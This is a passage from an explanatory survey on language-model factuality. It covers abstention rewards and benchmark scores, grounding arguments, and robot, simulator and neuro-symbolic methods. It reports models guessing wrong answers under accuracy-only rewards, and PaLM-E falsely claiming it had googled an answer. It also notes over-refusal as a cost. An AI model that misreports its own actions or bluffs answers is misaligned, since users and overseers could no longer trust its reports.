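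### AA-Omniscience in October 2026

The AA-Omniscience net score uses the same three values as the TruthRL reward. When Jackson and colleagues published the first results in November 2025, only three models scored above zero, and those gave slightly more correct answers than wrong ones. Version 1.1, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions, half as many as the original. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on the new version.

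*AA-Omniscience v1.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives each model a net score, which is the percentage of questions it answers correctly minus the percentage it answers wrongly. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy of any model, at 68%, and a net score of 46, so it must answer about 22% wrongly. Gemini 4 Argon has nearly the same net score and the lowest hallucination rate, which is the share of questions not answered correctly that a model answers wrongly. Its rate is 4%, which implies about 48% correct and 2% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which together imply about 59% correct and 5% wrong.

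The last three columns show the score per 100 questions for different values of L.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 59 | 54 | 45 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 68 | 46 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 48 | 46 | 42 |

Fable 5.1 gives about 20 more correct answers than Argon and about 20 more wrong ones. With L = 1, these cancel out. Someone who can easily check each answer might prefer Fable 5.1, but someone who has to act on answers without checking them would be much safer with Argon. The scores don't show how Google or Anthropic trained these models, so they are not evidence for any particular reward.

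Successive versions of one product can differ in the same way. On the original questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured accuracy of 65.4% for Claude Fable 5 and 67.2% for Fable 5.1, while the hallucination rate on missed questions rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. The newer model gave more correct answers and more wrong ones, so the net score stayed level and does not show the difference.

According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience now makes up 10% of the score in the company's general ranking of models, and the hallucination rate on missed questions makes up another 5%. Based on rounded figures, Argon earns about 9.6 of these 15 points and Fable 5.1 about 8.4, so guessing no longer automatically leads to a higher score.

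The combination has a flaw, however. If Fable 5.1 correctly answered one more question in 100 that it now declines, its accuracy would rise by one point, but its wrong answers as a share of missed questions would also rise, from 22 out of 32 to 22 out of 31. The two effects nearly cancel out, so the model would get almost no credit for the extra correct answer.

### What a better reward cannot change

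None of these rewards gives the model new facts for questions outside its training data. Without documents, the three-valued reward left Llama with slightly fewer correct answers than before, and its improvement came from replacing wrong answers with abstentions. Someone who wants to know who played the harmonica on *The Rockford Files* is better off with "I don't know" than with an invented name, but still has to look it up. Searching also takes some knowledge. In an example from Jackson and colleagues, a model that has never heard of the Model Context Protocol might respond to a question about MCP by searching for "Multi Client Persistence".

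Confident misconceptions also survive. Raising L from 1 to 3 moves the threshold from 50% to 75%, which doesn't affect a false belief that the model holds with 95% confidence. Suppressing that belief would require an L of at least 19, and the model would then also withhold every correct answer in which it had less than 95% confidence. Methods that rely on agreement between repeated answers can miss such beliefs too, as Terven and colleagues note, because a systematic error can recur every time. A reward based on an answer key can correct the belief if the question appears in training and the key is right.

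If the developer sets L too high, the model may refuse so often that users turn to a less careful one, and L does not capture this harm. Argon leaves about half of the AA-Omniscience questions without a full answer, but these questions are deliberately hard, so it probably refuses much less often in ordinary use.

### Reasoning training and abstention

Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem before answering, largely by reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, where a program can check the result. The usual reward depends only on whether the answer is right, so it encourages guessing, as the binary reward did in Wei and colleagues' experiment.

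Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) measured how training for reasoning affects abstention using *AbstentionBench*, which combines 20 datasets of questions that a model should decline, for example because they rest on a false premise or omit necessary information. The training reduced abstention by 24% on average. Abstention also fell in mathematics and science, the subjects on which developers train these models most heavily. A carefully written instruction to abstain when appropriate helped but did not solve the problem.

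Adding a reward for abstention may not be enough to reverse this. Jha and colleagues trained Granite on mathematics problems with r set to −0.25. Before training, the model answered "I don't know" to only 0.03% of the problems, even though the prompt included an instruction to do so when uncertain. After training, it never abstained, answering 66% of the problems correctly and 34% wrongly. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that a model sometimes produces, and Granite produced this one too rarely for the reward to have any effect.

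Jha and colleagues partly overcame this by first training the model on demonstrations in which they replaced a random 30% of the correct answers with "I don't know". With r at −0.5, the model then answered 35% of questions correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined to answer 39%. The demonstrations made abstention common enough for reinforcement learning to work on, but the model gave almost 50% fewer correct answers than it had without them.

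Later evaluations that Nguyen and colleagues review also found that neither larger models nor longer reasoning reliably fixes poor abstention. But reasoning models can learn to abstain. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini declined far more of the SimpleQA questions than the older o4-mini, though both models reason before they answer.

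## The case for grounding language in perception and action

Retrieval gives a model more text, and fine-tuning changes how it answers, but neither exposes it to the things words refer to, such as a harmonica or the Eiffel Tower. Some researchers consider this the underlying problem with language models and argue that words need grounding in perception and action. Grounding here means connecting words with things, which is different from the groundedness of a summary, meaning how well another text supports it.

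### The symbol grounding problem

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad asked readers to imagine learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each entry explains characters using only other characters. Cryptologists have deciphered ancient scripts under similar conditions, but they already had a language and experience of the world. A learner with neither would keep looking up characters without ever learning what any of them meant.

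Harnad considered programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules based only on the symbols' shapes. He argued that if a program's symbols connect only to other symbols, nothing inside the program gives them meaning. Any meaning in its output then comes from the people who read it, as it does with the words in a book.

Harnad proposed grounding a few basic words in perception and building the rest from them. Someone who has learned to recognise horses and stripes can identify a zebra at first sight if told it is a "horse with stripes". He saw neural networks as part of the solution because they could learn to pick out the visual features of horses. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that the difficulty returns with language models. These are also neural networks, but they learn from text alone, and their vectors seem as cut off from the world as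 Harnad's symbols.

*How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) states the dictionary argument mathematically, treating a dictionary as a network of words linked by their definitions. Nobody can learn every word from the dictionary alone, because some definitions are circular. But a learner who already knows a certain core of words can learn all the others from their definitions. So even if Harnad is right, a system may need to learn only some of its words through direct experience.

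### The octopus argument

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) apply a similar argument to language models. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker uses it to communicate. Understanding "Open the window!" requires working out what the speaker wants, which involves an actual window. Text contains the expressions but not the intentions behind them or the things they are about. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only to predict text cannot learn meaning, however much text it receives.

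They illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict B's replies to A. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus doesn't know what a coconut is, but it can get by with "Cool idea, great job!" Bender and Koller say it would fail when A, chased by a bear and holding only some sticks, asks how to make a weapon. When they gave GPT-2 a similar plea for help, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

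They accept that some training data contain more than bare text. Collections of code, for example, include tests that pair a program's input with the correct output, and a learner able to interpret these tests would have partial grounding. The argument therefore applies most directly to base models, and less clearly to assistants, which also learn from people's judgments of their answers.

### What people leave unwritten

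*Experience Grounds Language* (Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues, 2020) gives a more practical reason to go beyond text. People assume that others see and hear the same things they do, so they leave many of those things unwritten, which is called reporting bias. A model trained on text will therefore lack some of the knowledge that readers use to understand that text.

Bisk and colleagues distinguish five levels of experience: small text collections, the internet, sights and sounds, physical action, and social life. They expected models trained on text to struggle to decide whether someone parked in a compact space because it looked "big" or "small" enough. Video should help a model judge whether a car will fit through a tunnel. But they thought a model that only watches would probably be unable to tell whether a ceramic or a paper plate makes the better frisbee, because it has never thrown anything.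 The social level matters for understanding that a sign reading "BULL" on a fence is a warning about an animal on the other side.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who led AI research at Meta for years, makes the related argument that people and animals learn how the physical world works mainly by watching it and acting in it. He says text records only a small part of this knowledge, and concludes that a model that only predicts words will not plan reliably in the world. He proposes training models, for example on video, to predict how a scene will develop, using its important features instead of every pixel.

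Predictions about what language models will get wrong can be tested, and some have not held up. Coelho Mollo and Millière noted in 2023 that models often gave plausible answers to questions such as how to build a coconut catapult. But the original examples are no longer good tests, because newer models may have been trained on the papers that contain them.

### Meaning and accuracy are separate questions

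These arguments often conflate two claims. The meaning thesis is that words have no meaning for a system without perception, and the accuracy thesis is that such a system will make more mistakes.

The meaning thesis does not entail the accuracy thesis. Harnad himself relies on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese follows rules for manipulating Chinese characters and writes answers indistinguishable from a native speaker's. Harnad concludes that the man does not understand Chinese, and that a computer following the same rules would not understand it either. But because the answers are assumed to be as good as a native speaker's, the thought experiment can't show that a lack of understanding leads to wrong ones. A printed encyclopedia likewise gives Gustave Eiffel's date of birth correctly without understanding the words it contains.

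Getting from the meaning thesis to the accuracy thesis requires a further premise, that some questions can be answered reliably only by a system that connects words with things. Bender and Koller defend something close to this. They argue that people always find new things to talk about, so an octopus that doesn't understand meaning would have to memorise infinitely many replies. But a system can also generalise from patterns in text, and how well that works is an empirical question. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's version of the story, the castaways may never notice the octopus.

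Bender and Koller make a similar concession about translation. Some programs learn to translate from separate texts in two languages, without any translated examples. They write that if these programs became as accurate as those trained on translated examples, it would follow that accurate translation does not require understanding.

The accuracy thesis can also be true even if the meaning thesis is false. Someone who has never thrown a plate may know what "frisbee" means and still choose the wrong plate to use as one.

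Part of the confusion comes from different meanings of the word "understanding". *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) points out that text is obviously enough if understanding means knowing how language is structured, and obviously not enough if it means being able to act in the world. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) argues that the octopus argument is convincing under some common definitions of meaning, but objects to researchers citing it as if it had revealed a particular defect in recent models.

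For factual reliability, only the accuracy thesis matters directly, and it matters far more for questions about physical surroundings than for historical facts.

### Replies to the meaning thesis

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the assumption that a word gets its meaning from the thing it refers to. "Perpetual motion machine" is meaningful although no such machine can exist. Even the meaning of "postage stamp" does not depend on any particular object, since people can imagine stamps made of clear glass or stamps that exist only online. These stamps all share the role of something a person pays for so that a letter will be delivered. On this view, called conceptual role theory, a word's meaning lies mainly in its relations to other concepts, as "postage stamp" relates to "payment", "letter" and "delivery".

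A model can learn many such relations from text. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement. People's concepts produced the text, just as gravity produced the movement, so a learner may be able to infer something about those concepts from the text. They accept that the octopus could not pick out a coconut, but they treat this as a gap in its concept of a coconut, since it would still know other things about coconuts. They also expect that perception and action would make a model's concepts richer and more like people's.

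Others reply that text is connected to the world through the people who wrote it. People can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without having seen it because they belong to a community that has long used the name. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Mandelkern and Linzen argue that language models may inherit reference from the same community. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) offers a statistical version of this reply. Models trained separately on text and on images tend to arrive at similar arrangements of concepts, which suggests that text preserves some of the structure of what its writers saw.

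If writers pass on their contact with the world, they also pass on their mistakes. A model that learned about the Eiffel Tower from the misprinted leaflet could refer to the right tower and still give 1899 as its opening year. The reply therefore supports the claim that a model's words can have meaning, but does little to show that the model's statements are true.

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that words must connect to the world but deny that this requires a body or a camera. They distinguish five kinds of grounding:

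| Kind of grounding | What it connects |
|---|---|
| Referential | A word or internal state with the thing it represents |
| Sensorimotor | A word with stored perceptions and movements |
| Relational | A word with other words |
| Communicative | One speaker's understanding with another's |
| Epistemic | A word with facts in a database |

"The Vector Grounding Problem" argues that only referential grounding, which connects internal states to things in the world, solves Harnad's problem. Linking the word "dog" to a stored image of a dog connects two things inside the system, but doesn't explain how the image represents real dogs. Training on images therefore doesn't guarantee referential grounding, and a model trained only on text could have it. The paper suggests that RLHF can give a model's internal states the right kind of causal history for this grounding, though it does not claim that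 the model has any conception of truth.

Raters often prefer convincing but wrong answers, so RLHF can make a model's answers less accurate even if it connects the model's words to the world.

*Agentic Large Language Models* cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the language-processing specialists agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. It also describes the view of Ellie Pavlick, who argues that thought experiments alone cannot settle the question and that researchers should examine whether models' internal representations have the structure that grounding is supposed to provide.

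### Matching words to colours and directions

Piantadosi and Hill cite two experiments of this kind from 2021. Abdou and colleagues found that a model trained on text had recovered important parts of the geometry of colour, meaning which colours are close together and which are far apart. Patel and Pavlick found that text-trained models needed only a few examples to align their own structure for colour and direction words with a grounded representation of colours and directions.

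Colour codes show why a model may need only a few examples to connect words to what they describe. Each code gives the amounts of red, green and blue in a colour, on a scale from 0 to 255. Suppose a prompt gives the codes for red (255, 0, 0), blue (0, 0, 255) and navy (0, 0, 128), and asks for maroon. A model that has learned from text that maroon is a dark red, as navy is a dark blue, can work out (128, 0, 0). However, lists of colour codes are common on the web, so the model might remember the answer instead. A stricter test changes the scheme so that a remembered answer would be wrong. If the examples rotate the compass so that north points right, the model should place south on the left.

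The result fits the finding about dictionaries, since a little grounding can connect a much larger vocabulary. But it doesn't refute Harnad, who could reply that colour codes are just more symbols and the model still hasn't seen red. Accuracy depends on whether the model gets the mapping right, and text seems to supply much of what it needs for colours and directions.

### How models rate the experience behind words

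Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested a much wider range of concepts in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (*Nature Human Behaviour*), comparing ratings by people and models for about 4,442 English words. The human ratings came from two existing collections, with 829 and 3,500 participants.

The ratings covered 18 dimensions. Seven were not directly about the senses or movement, such as how pleasant or concrete a word's meaning is. Six concerned perception, including smell, touch and sensations inside the body. The other five concerned movement, such as how much people experience a flower through actions of the torso. The models initially responded that they had no bodies, so Xu and colleagues asked how much "human beings" experience each concept.

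Xu and colleagues tested two models trained only on text, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM, and two also trained on images, GPT-4 and Gemini. Because people also disagree about such ratings, the researchers compared each model's agreement with individual people to the agreement between two people. The table shows the number of dimensions on which the model's agreement was not measurably lower.

| Model | Training data | Non-sensorimotor (of 7) | Sensory (of 6) | Motor (of 5) |
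|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Altogether, the models matched people in 16 of 28 comparisons on the non-sensorimotor dimensions, 4 of 24 on the sensory ones and 2 of 20 on the motor ones. The pattern hardly changed when Xu and colleagues controlled for how concrete the words were, so the difference between concrete words like "flower" and abstract words like "justice" does not fully explain it.

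To estimate the effect of training on images, they measured how strongly each dimension correlated with vision in the human ratings. The correlation was 0.69 for how easily people can picture a concept and 0.01 for taste. They then compared these correlations with each company's improvement from its text-only model to the one trained on images. Correlation with vision accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and about 26% between PaLM and Gemini. The benefit also extended to touch, which people associate with sight.

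This is suggestive, but the models in each pair differed in more than their exposure to images, and the companies did not publish enough detail to separate the causes. GPT-4 also came much closer than GPT-3.5 to the human benchmark on taste, falling short by 0.05 standard deviations rather than 2.79, and exposure to images is unlikely to explain that improvement. DeepSeek-V3, a later text-only model, performed about as well as GPT-4, so other improvements in training may produce similar gains.

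The study offers limited support for the accuracy thesis. It shows that these models, most of them from 2023, misjudged how people experience many concepts, especially through movement. But a model could underrate how much people use their hands to experience a flower and still correctly state when daisies bloom.

Xu and colleagues give two possible reasons for the poor results on movement. People may seldom describe their movements in writing, in which case more detailed written descriptions could close much of the gap. Knowledge of movement may also depend more on having a body, and a model would then need experience of acting.

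## What robots, simulators and images can correct

A language model's plan for cleaning up a spilled drink can be sensible in general but unworkable in a particular room. The model may suggest a vacuum cleaner when there isn't one, or when the robot it controls cannot use one. Feedback from cameras, robots and simulators can correct such errors, and engineers have found several ways to give the model this feedback.

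### Weighing usefulness against the chance of success

Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, built SayCan, a system in which a language model chooses a kitchen robot's next action. The robot has a fixed list of skills, such as "find a sponge" or "go to the table", and SayCan ranks them by

P(useful | instruction) × P(success | current scene).

The language model supplies the probability that a skill is useful by scoring how likely the skill's description is as the next line of a plan, rather than writing a plan freely. A separate network estimates from the robot's camera image whether the skill would work at that moment. It learned this through reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for completing a skill and 0 for failing.

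Suppose someone has spilled a drink and there is no sponge in view. The language model gives "pick up the sponge" a probability of 0.6 and "find a sponge" a probability of 0.3. The robot has a 0.1 chance of picking up a sponge it can't see, but a 0.8 chance of finding one. The products are 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, so the robot looks for the sponge first. Once the sponge is in view, the chance of picking it up rises and that skill scores highest. The program adds each chosen step to the model's input and repeats the calculation until the best option is "done".

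The formula assumes that a failed skill makes no progress, so it doesn't account for failures that make things worse, such as the robot knocking over a second glass.

In a mock kitchen, SayCan planned correctly for 84% of 101 instructions, and the robot completed 74%. In a real office kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. Without the success estimates, 67% of the plans were correct. The estimates helped most with 11 instructions that depended on the current state of the robot or the room, raising correct plans from 18% to 64%. For plainly worded instructions such as "Move the rice chips to the far counter", 93% of plans were correct with or without the estimates.

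Ahn and colleagues attributed 65% of the remaining errors to the language model and 35% to the success estimates. On long tasks, the model often stopped too early, for instance after bringing one of two objects. A success estimate can rule out an impossible action, but it doesn't prevent the model from leaving out the second object.

### Telling the model what happened

SayCan also gives the language model no feedback when an action fails. If the sponge slips from the gripper, the model's input still lists "pick up the sponge" as a step taken. *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) adds this feedback as text. After each action, a program can add a line on whether the action succeeded and another listing the objects in view, and the model uses these to plan its next step.

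Across 120 kitchen trials, SayCan completed 30.8% of tasks. Giving it reports of success or failure raised this to 48.7%, and adding reports about objects raised it to 60.4%. In trials where people deliberately disrupted the robot, SayCan failed every task involving drawers, while the versions with feedback completed 44.4%.

A smaller experiment with a robot arm shows why both kinds of report matter. The arm had to stack blocks in one task and separate fruit from bottles in another, with ten runs of each. When the model received a list of objects only at the start, it succeeded in 20% of runs. Updating the list after each step raised this to 45%, reporting success or failure raised it to 40%, and doing both raised it to 90%. The updated list included objects that had at first been hidden by other objects, and reports of failure prompted the robot to retry its grasps.

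In the kitchen experiment, people supplied the reports about objects, so the results show the value of accurate reports more than the value of a camera. An automatic detector can wrongly report a failure, which makes the robot repeat a completed action, or wrongly report a success, which makes the model plan from a false premise. But reports don't have to be perfect to help, since software supplied all of them in the experiment with the arm and they were still useful.

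The model can also ignore a correct report. Huang and colleagues found that it sometimes did this and proposed actions involving objects that were not in the scene. A model with retrieval may similarly contradict the document in its input.

### Putting images into the model's input

A list of objects leaves out much of what a camera records, such as each block's exact position. Driess, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *PaLM-E*, therefore put images directly into the model's input. A language model converts each token into a vector before processing it. PaLM-E uses an encoder to convert an image into a series of vectors of the same length, then places them among the word vectors. A user can then include two photographs in a question and ask what happened between them.

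PaLM-E can judge from an image whether a robot's action succeeded. One version had an F1 score of 0.91 on this task, compared with 0.73 for PaLI, an image and text model with no training on robots. The scores were 0.87 and 0.62 for judging whether an action was possible in the current scene. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and missed cases.

Training on data from the web and from other robots helped PaLM-E plan. In a test of grasping and stacking with only 320 training examples per planning task, it succeeded about 74% of the time when trained on the full mixture of data, compared with about 32% when trained only on data from the robot being tested.

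General language ability did not benefit similarly. Driess and colleagues compared PaLM-E with the original language models on 21 general language benchmarks. The smallest version lost 87.3% of its performance at generating text, and the largest lost 3.9%. Robot data made up only 8.9% of the training mixture, so most of this loss may have come from the other images and text. Developers can avoid the loss by keeping the language model's weights fixed and training only the part that converts images into input for the model. The version that scored 0.91 and 0.87 used this method.

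### Asking for help

An instruction can be ambiguous even when the robot can see the room well. If someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter, the robot should ask which one they mean. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a system designed to decide when to ask.

KnowNo has a language model propose four possible actions, then adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model gives each option a probability. KnowNo keeps every option above a threshold, acts if only one remains, and otherwise asks a person to choose.

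It sets the threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses examples with known answers. Suppose a developer has 400 scenarios and wants the correct option to stay in the set at least 85% of the time. For each scenario, the developer records the probability that the model assigned to the correct option, then sorts the 400 probabilities from highest to lowest. The threshold is the 341st probability, because 85% of 401 is 340.85, which rounds up to 341.

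If that number is 0.2, KnowNo keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.2. If the plastic bowl gets 0.5, the metal bowl 0.35 and the other three options 0.05 each, two options remain and the robot asks. If the plastic bowl gets 0.85, no other option can reach 0.2, so the robot goes ahead.

If a new scenario comes from the same source as the 400 examples, its correct option is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it reaches the threshold is therefore at least 341/401, or just over 85%. The examples might be unrepresentative by chance, so Ren and colleagues use a slightly more cautious threshold, which makes the 85% guarantee hold for 99% of possible sets of examples.

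KnowNo works even when the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, though the robot then asks for help more often. GPT-3.5, for example, favoured the options labelled D and E regardless of their content. KnowNo still reached its target with GPT-3.5, but asked for help in 86% of scenarios, compared with 67% with Google's PaLM 2.

A plan with several steps needs a stricter test because every step has to be right. KnowNo therefore records the lowest probability the model gives to a correct option at any step and uses it to set a threshold for the whole plan.

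The guarantee requires new scenarios to be independent draws from the same distribution as the examples. A developer who calibrates a robot in an office kitchen can't assume the guarantee holds in a workshop. The description of the scene must also be correct. If the object detector misses the metal bowl, KnowNo may fail to ask for help. The person must answer correctly too, and the robot must be able to carry out the action.

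In a real kitchen with a target of 85%, KnowNo chose correct plans 87% of the time, but the robot completed 76% of the tasks. Without help, the robot planned correctly 62% of the time and completed 51% of the tasks. With a simpler rule, which added options until their combined probability passed a set level, the robot needed help in 81% of scenarios to match KnowNo's planning. The scenarios were deliberately ambiguous, so a robot would probably ask for help less often in ordinary use.

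### Running an experiment before answering

A simulator can provide evidence without a robot. In *Mind's Eye*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3 which of two baseballs would land first if dropped from the same height. It chose the heavier one. In their system, a small language model translates such a question into code for the physics simulator MuJoCo. MuJoCo runs the experiment, and a program adds the result to GPT-3's input as a hint, for example that both balls have the same acceleration. This works like retrieval, except that the added information comes from a simulation instead of a document.

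They tested the system on about 3,900 textbook-style comparisons from six areas of mechanics. The table shows GPT-3's accuracy without and with the simulator, in per cent. For the last column, the prompt also included five worked examples.

| Scene | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Motion | 21.5 → 52.0 | 34.3 → 82.5 |
| Friction | 24.3 → 57.0 | 40.0 → 82.1 |
| Free fall | 22.2 → 30.3 | 44.5 → 89.8 |
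| Thrown objects | 27.0 → 65.7 | 31.8 → 83.8 |
| Collisions | 26.5 → 54.0 | 44.8 → 79.0 |
| Slopes | 22.6 → 52.3 | 33.9 → 87.8 |
| Average | 24.0 → 51.9 | 38.2 → 84.2 |

Accuracy improved on every type of question, though only a little on free fall without worked examples. InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, rose from 68.6% to 99.1% with the simulator and five examples, so GPT-3 seems to have had trouble using the hints.

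When Liu and colleagues replaced the simulation results with wrong ones, GPT-3's accuracy fell to 24.6% without examples in the prompt and 39.6% with them, about the same as with no simulator. The benefit therefore came from correct results, not from the extra text.

However, the test favours the method. MuJoCo produced both the hints and the answer key, so a high score shows that the system can translate a question and use the result, but not that the simulator matches the world. The translation model had also trained on 200,000 examples generated by programs from templates for the same 39 kinds of question. All the questions concerned mechanics, so the results don't show whether the method works in history, law or medicine.

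*Language Models Meet World Models* (2023) describes a way to put simulated experience into a model's weights. The experience comes from VirtualHome, a simulator of household activities where an action might be grabbing an apple and the state of the world might include "apple on table". Some examples come from a search program that tries sequences of actions to find one that reaches a goal, and others come from random exploration. The language model then trains on these examples.

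Such training could teach a model that an apple is no longer on the table after someone picks it up. The method also restricts how much training can change the weights that matter most for the model's existing abilities. This is meant to protect what the model already knows, but training in a simulated kitchen would not teach it new general knowledge, such as a historical date.

*Dyna-Mind* (2025) trains agents to predict the results of their actions, using records of real attempts. The method improved their performance on box-pushing puzzles, simulated household chores and Android phone tasks. However, these tests measure whether an agent completes a task, not whether it answers factual questions correctly.

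### Seeing things that are not there

Perception also adds errors, because a model can describe an object that isn't in the image. CHAIR, a measure from 2018, compares the objects a caption mentions with a list of the objects in the image. If a caption mentions a table, a cup, a chair and a spoon, but the image has no spoon, one of the four objects is a hallucination and the rate is 25%. A caption that mentions only the table would score 0%, so CHAIR favours short captions, just as claim-level rates favour short answers.

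POPE, a 2023 test, consists of yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a spoon in the image?" Half of the questions are about absent objects, so a model that always answers yes scores only 50%. The hardest questions are about absent objects that often appear with those in the image, such as a keyboard in a photograph of a desk and monitor. A model that answers yes to these is probably relying on an association in its weights instead of the image.

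Newer tests, such as the Multimodal part of FACTS, check more than whether objects are present. No model reached 50% on FACTS Multimodal in the December 2025 results.

Robots face a related problem when an instruction assumes something false about the room. *HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models in two simulators with tasks that did not match the scene, such as searching for a refrigerator that does not exist. These tasks raised hallucination rates to as much as 40 times the rate with ordinary prompts. The ratio doesn't show how common the error was, since a rise from 0.1% to 4% and one from 1% to 40% are both fortyfold. The researchers also designed the tasks to provoke hallucinations. Still, they found that the models could reason about the scene but failed to resolve the mismatch. It would be better for the robot to report that there is no refrigerator, much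 as a model should reject a question with a false premise.

### Predicting what a camera would show

A single photograph doesn't show what is behind a sofa or how a room looks from the other side. World models, networks that predict how a scene changes as someone moves or acts, can supply a guess. *MindJourney* (2025) connects one to a model that answers questions about images. The system explores possible camera movements, generates the views they would produce and keeps the most informative ones as extra input. All four models tested scored higher on SAT, a test of spatial reasoning, without further training.

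*WorldMind* (2026) lets the model reason from the world model's internal representation instead of from generated pictures. Its tests cover distances, spatial relations, changes of viewpoint and navigation.

Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in 2025, learns from video to predict a scene's main features, as LeCun recommends. After further training on recordings of robots, it can compare several movements and choose the one it predicts will bring a robot arm closest to its goal.

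A world model's predictions are useful for planning, but weaker evidence than observations. The model may generate a plausible cup behind the sofa when nothing is there, and only moving the camera would reveal the mistake.

A model may also generate pictures without using them to reach its answer. *Mental Imagery That Matters* (2026) tested models that alternate between written reasoning and generated visual states before they answer. Altering the visual states showed that they mostly had no causal effect on the result, so a picture in a model's reasoning does not prove that the answer depends on it. The usual training objective rewards the right text, which a model can often produce without using the visual states. The paper proposes AnchorSim, a training method that compares the model's predictions with and without the visual states and rewards a measurable difference.

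### Facts that a camera cannot check

Feedback from a robot's surroundings can't confirm a date of birth, the wording of a statute or what happened that morning in another country. A photograph of a plaque or a page of law can supply such a fact, but the system is then relying on written text, which may be wrong or out of date.

Answering many questions about images also requires facts that the images don't contain. In one demonstration, Driess and colleagues gave PaLM-E a photograph of a basketball game and asked which team had last won a championship. The model identified the New York Knicks and the Boston Celtics, and answered that the Celtics had won in 2008. It could have identified the teams from their uniforms, but the year had to come from its weights. PaLM-E added that it was unsure and had just googled the answer, although it had no search engine.

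Newer robots can combine the two kinds of evidence. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, released in 2025, plans from images and can also search the web. In one of the company's examples, a robot sorting rubbish according to local recycling rules needs the camera to identify a bottle and the search engine to find out which bin it belongs in.

Ahn and colleagues left open whether a robot's experience could also make the language model itself more factual. None of the experiments described here tests a model with and without embodied training on a factuality benchmark such as SimpleQA. The closest evidence comes from PaLM-E, where embodied training reduced performance on language benchmarks.

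## Translating language into programs, logic and knowledge graphs

The *Mind's Eye* system answered physics questions by turning them into code for a simulator. Neuro-symbolic systems do the same with engines that calculate or deduce exactly. A language model translates the question into a formal language, a symbolic engine computes the result, and the system returns it as text, using a fixed template or a sentence written by the model.

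The engine computes exactly what the model writes, so the answer depends on the translation. A program that calculates Eiffel's age when his tower opened returns 56 if it compares the full dates, but 57 if it only subtracts the years.

### Programs run by an interpreter

In program-aided reasoning, a model reads a word problem and writes a short program, which an interpreter runs to produce the answer. In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) prompted a model with a few solved examples in which every line of code gives a quantity a descriptive name, such as "money left". The model then wrote a similar program for each new problem.

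Gao and colleagues tested Codex, an OpenAI model of that time, so their results are now dated. When Codex reasoned step by step in ordinary text (chain of thought), it solved 65.6% of the school-level problems in the GSM8K test. When it wrote programs instead, it solved 72.0%. The gain was much larger on GSM-Hard, which replaces one number in each problem with a random integer of up to seven digits, and where the score rose from 23.1% to 61.2%. The researchers also compared 25 pairs of text answers to the easy and hard versions of a problem, and in 16 pairs the reasoning was nearly identical. Most of the failures on large numbers therefore seem to have been mistakes in arithmetic, which an interpreter doesn't make.

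An interpreter does not correct other mistakes. In one problem, a bakery bakes 200 loaves, sells 93 and then 39, and gets 6 unsold loaves back from a shop. In its chain of thought, the model subtracted the returned loaves and got 62, when the correct answer is 74. If the model had put the same minus sign in a program, the interpreter would also have returned 62.

### Logical formulas given to a solver

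A program has to set out the steps to the answer, but many problems only state conditions, and working out the steps is the hard part. *SatLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) divides the work into parsing the text, planning the steps and executing them. An interpreter only executes the steps, whereas a solver also plans them.

For example, the model might write the equations x + y = 3 and x − y = 1, and the goal x − 2. The solver finds that x is 2 and y is 1, and returns 0. Ye and colleagues tested this with Codex on word problems that people solve with systems of equations. Codex scored 46.5% with chain of thought, 43.4% with programs and 69.4% with formulas. On ordinary word problems, its scores with programs and formulas were about the same.

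A solver can also reveal some bad translations. If the model writes x = y + 1 and y = x + 1, no numbers satisfy both equations. If it writes only x = y + 1 and x > 0, many answers fit. The system can abstain in both cases, while an interpreter would detect only code that fails to run.

*Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) applied the approach to logic puzzles, using a different solver for each type. The model translates the premises and a question into formulas. The solver returns a verdict such as "true", "false" or "unknown", or an arrangement that meets all the conditions. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy in per cent, and the share of its translations that the solver could run.

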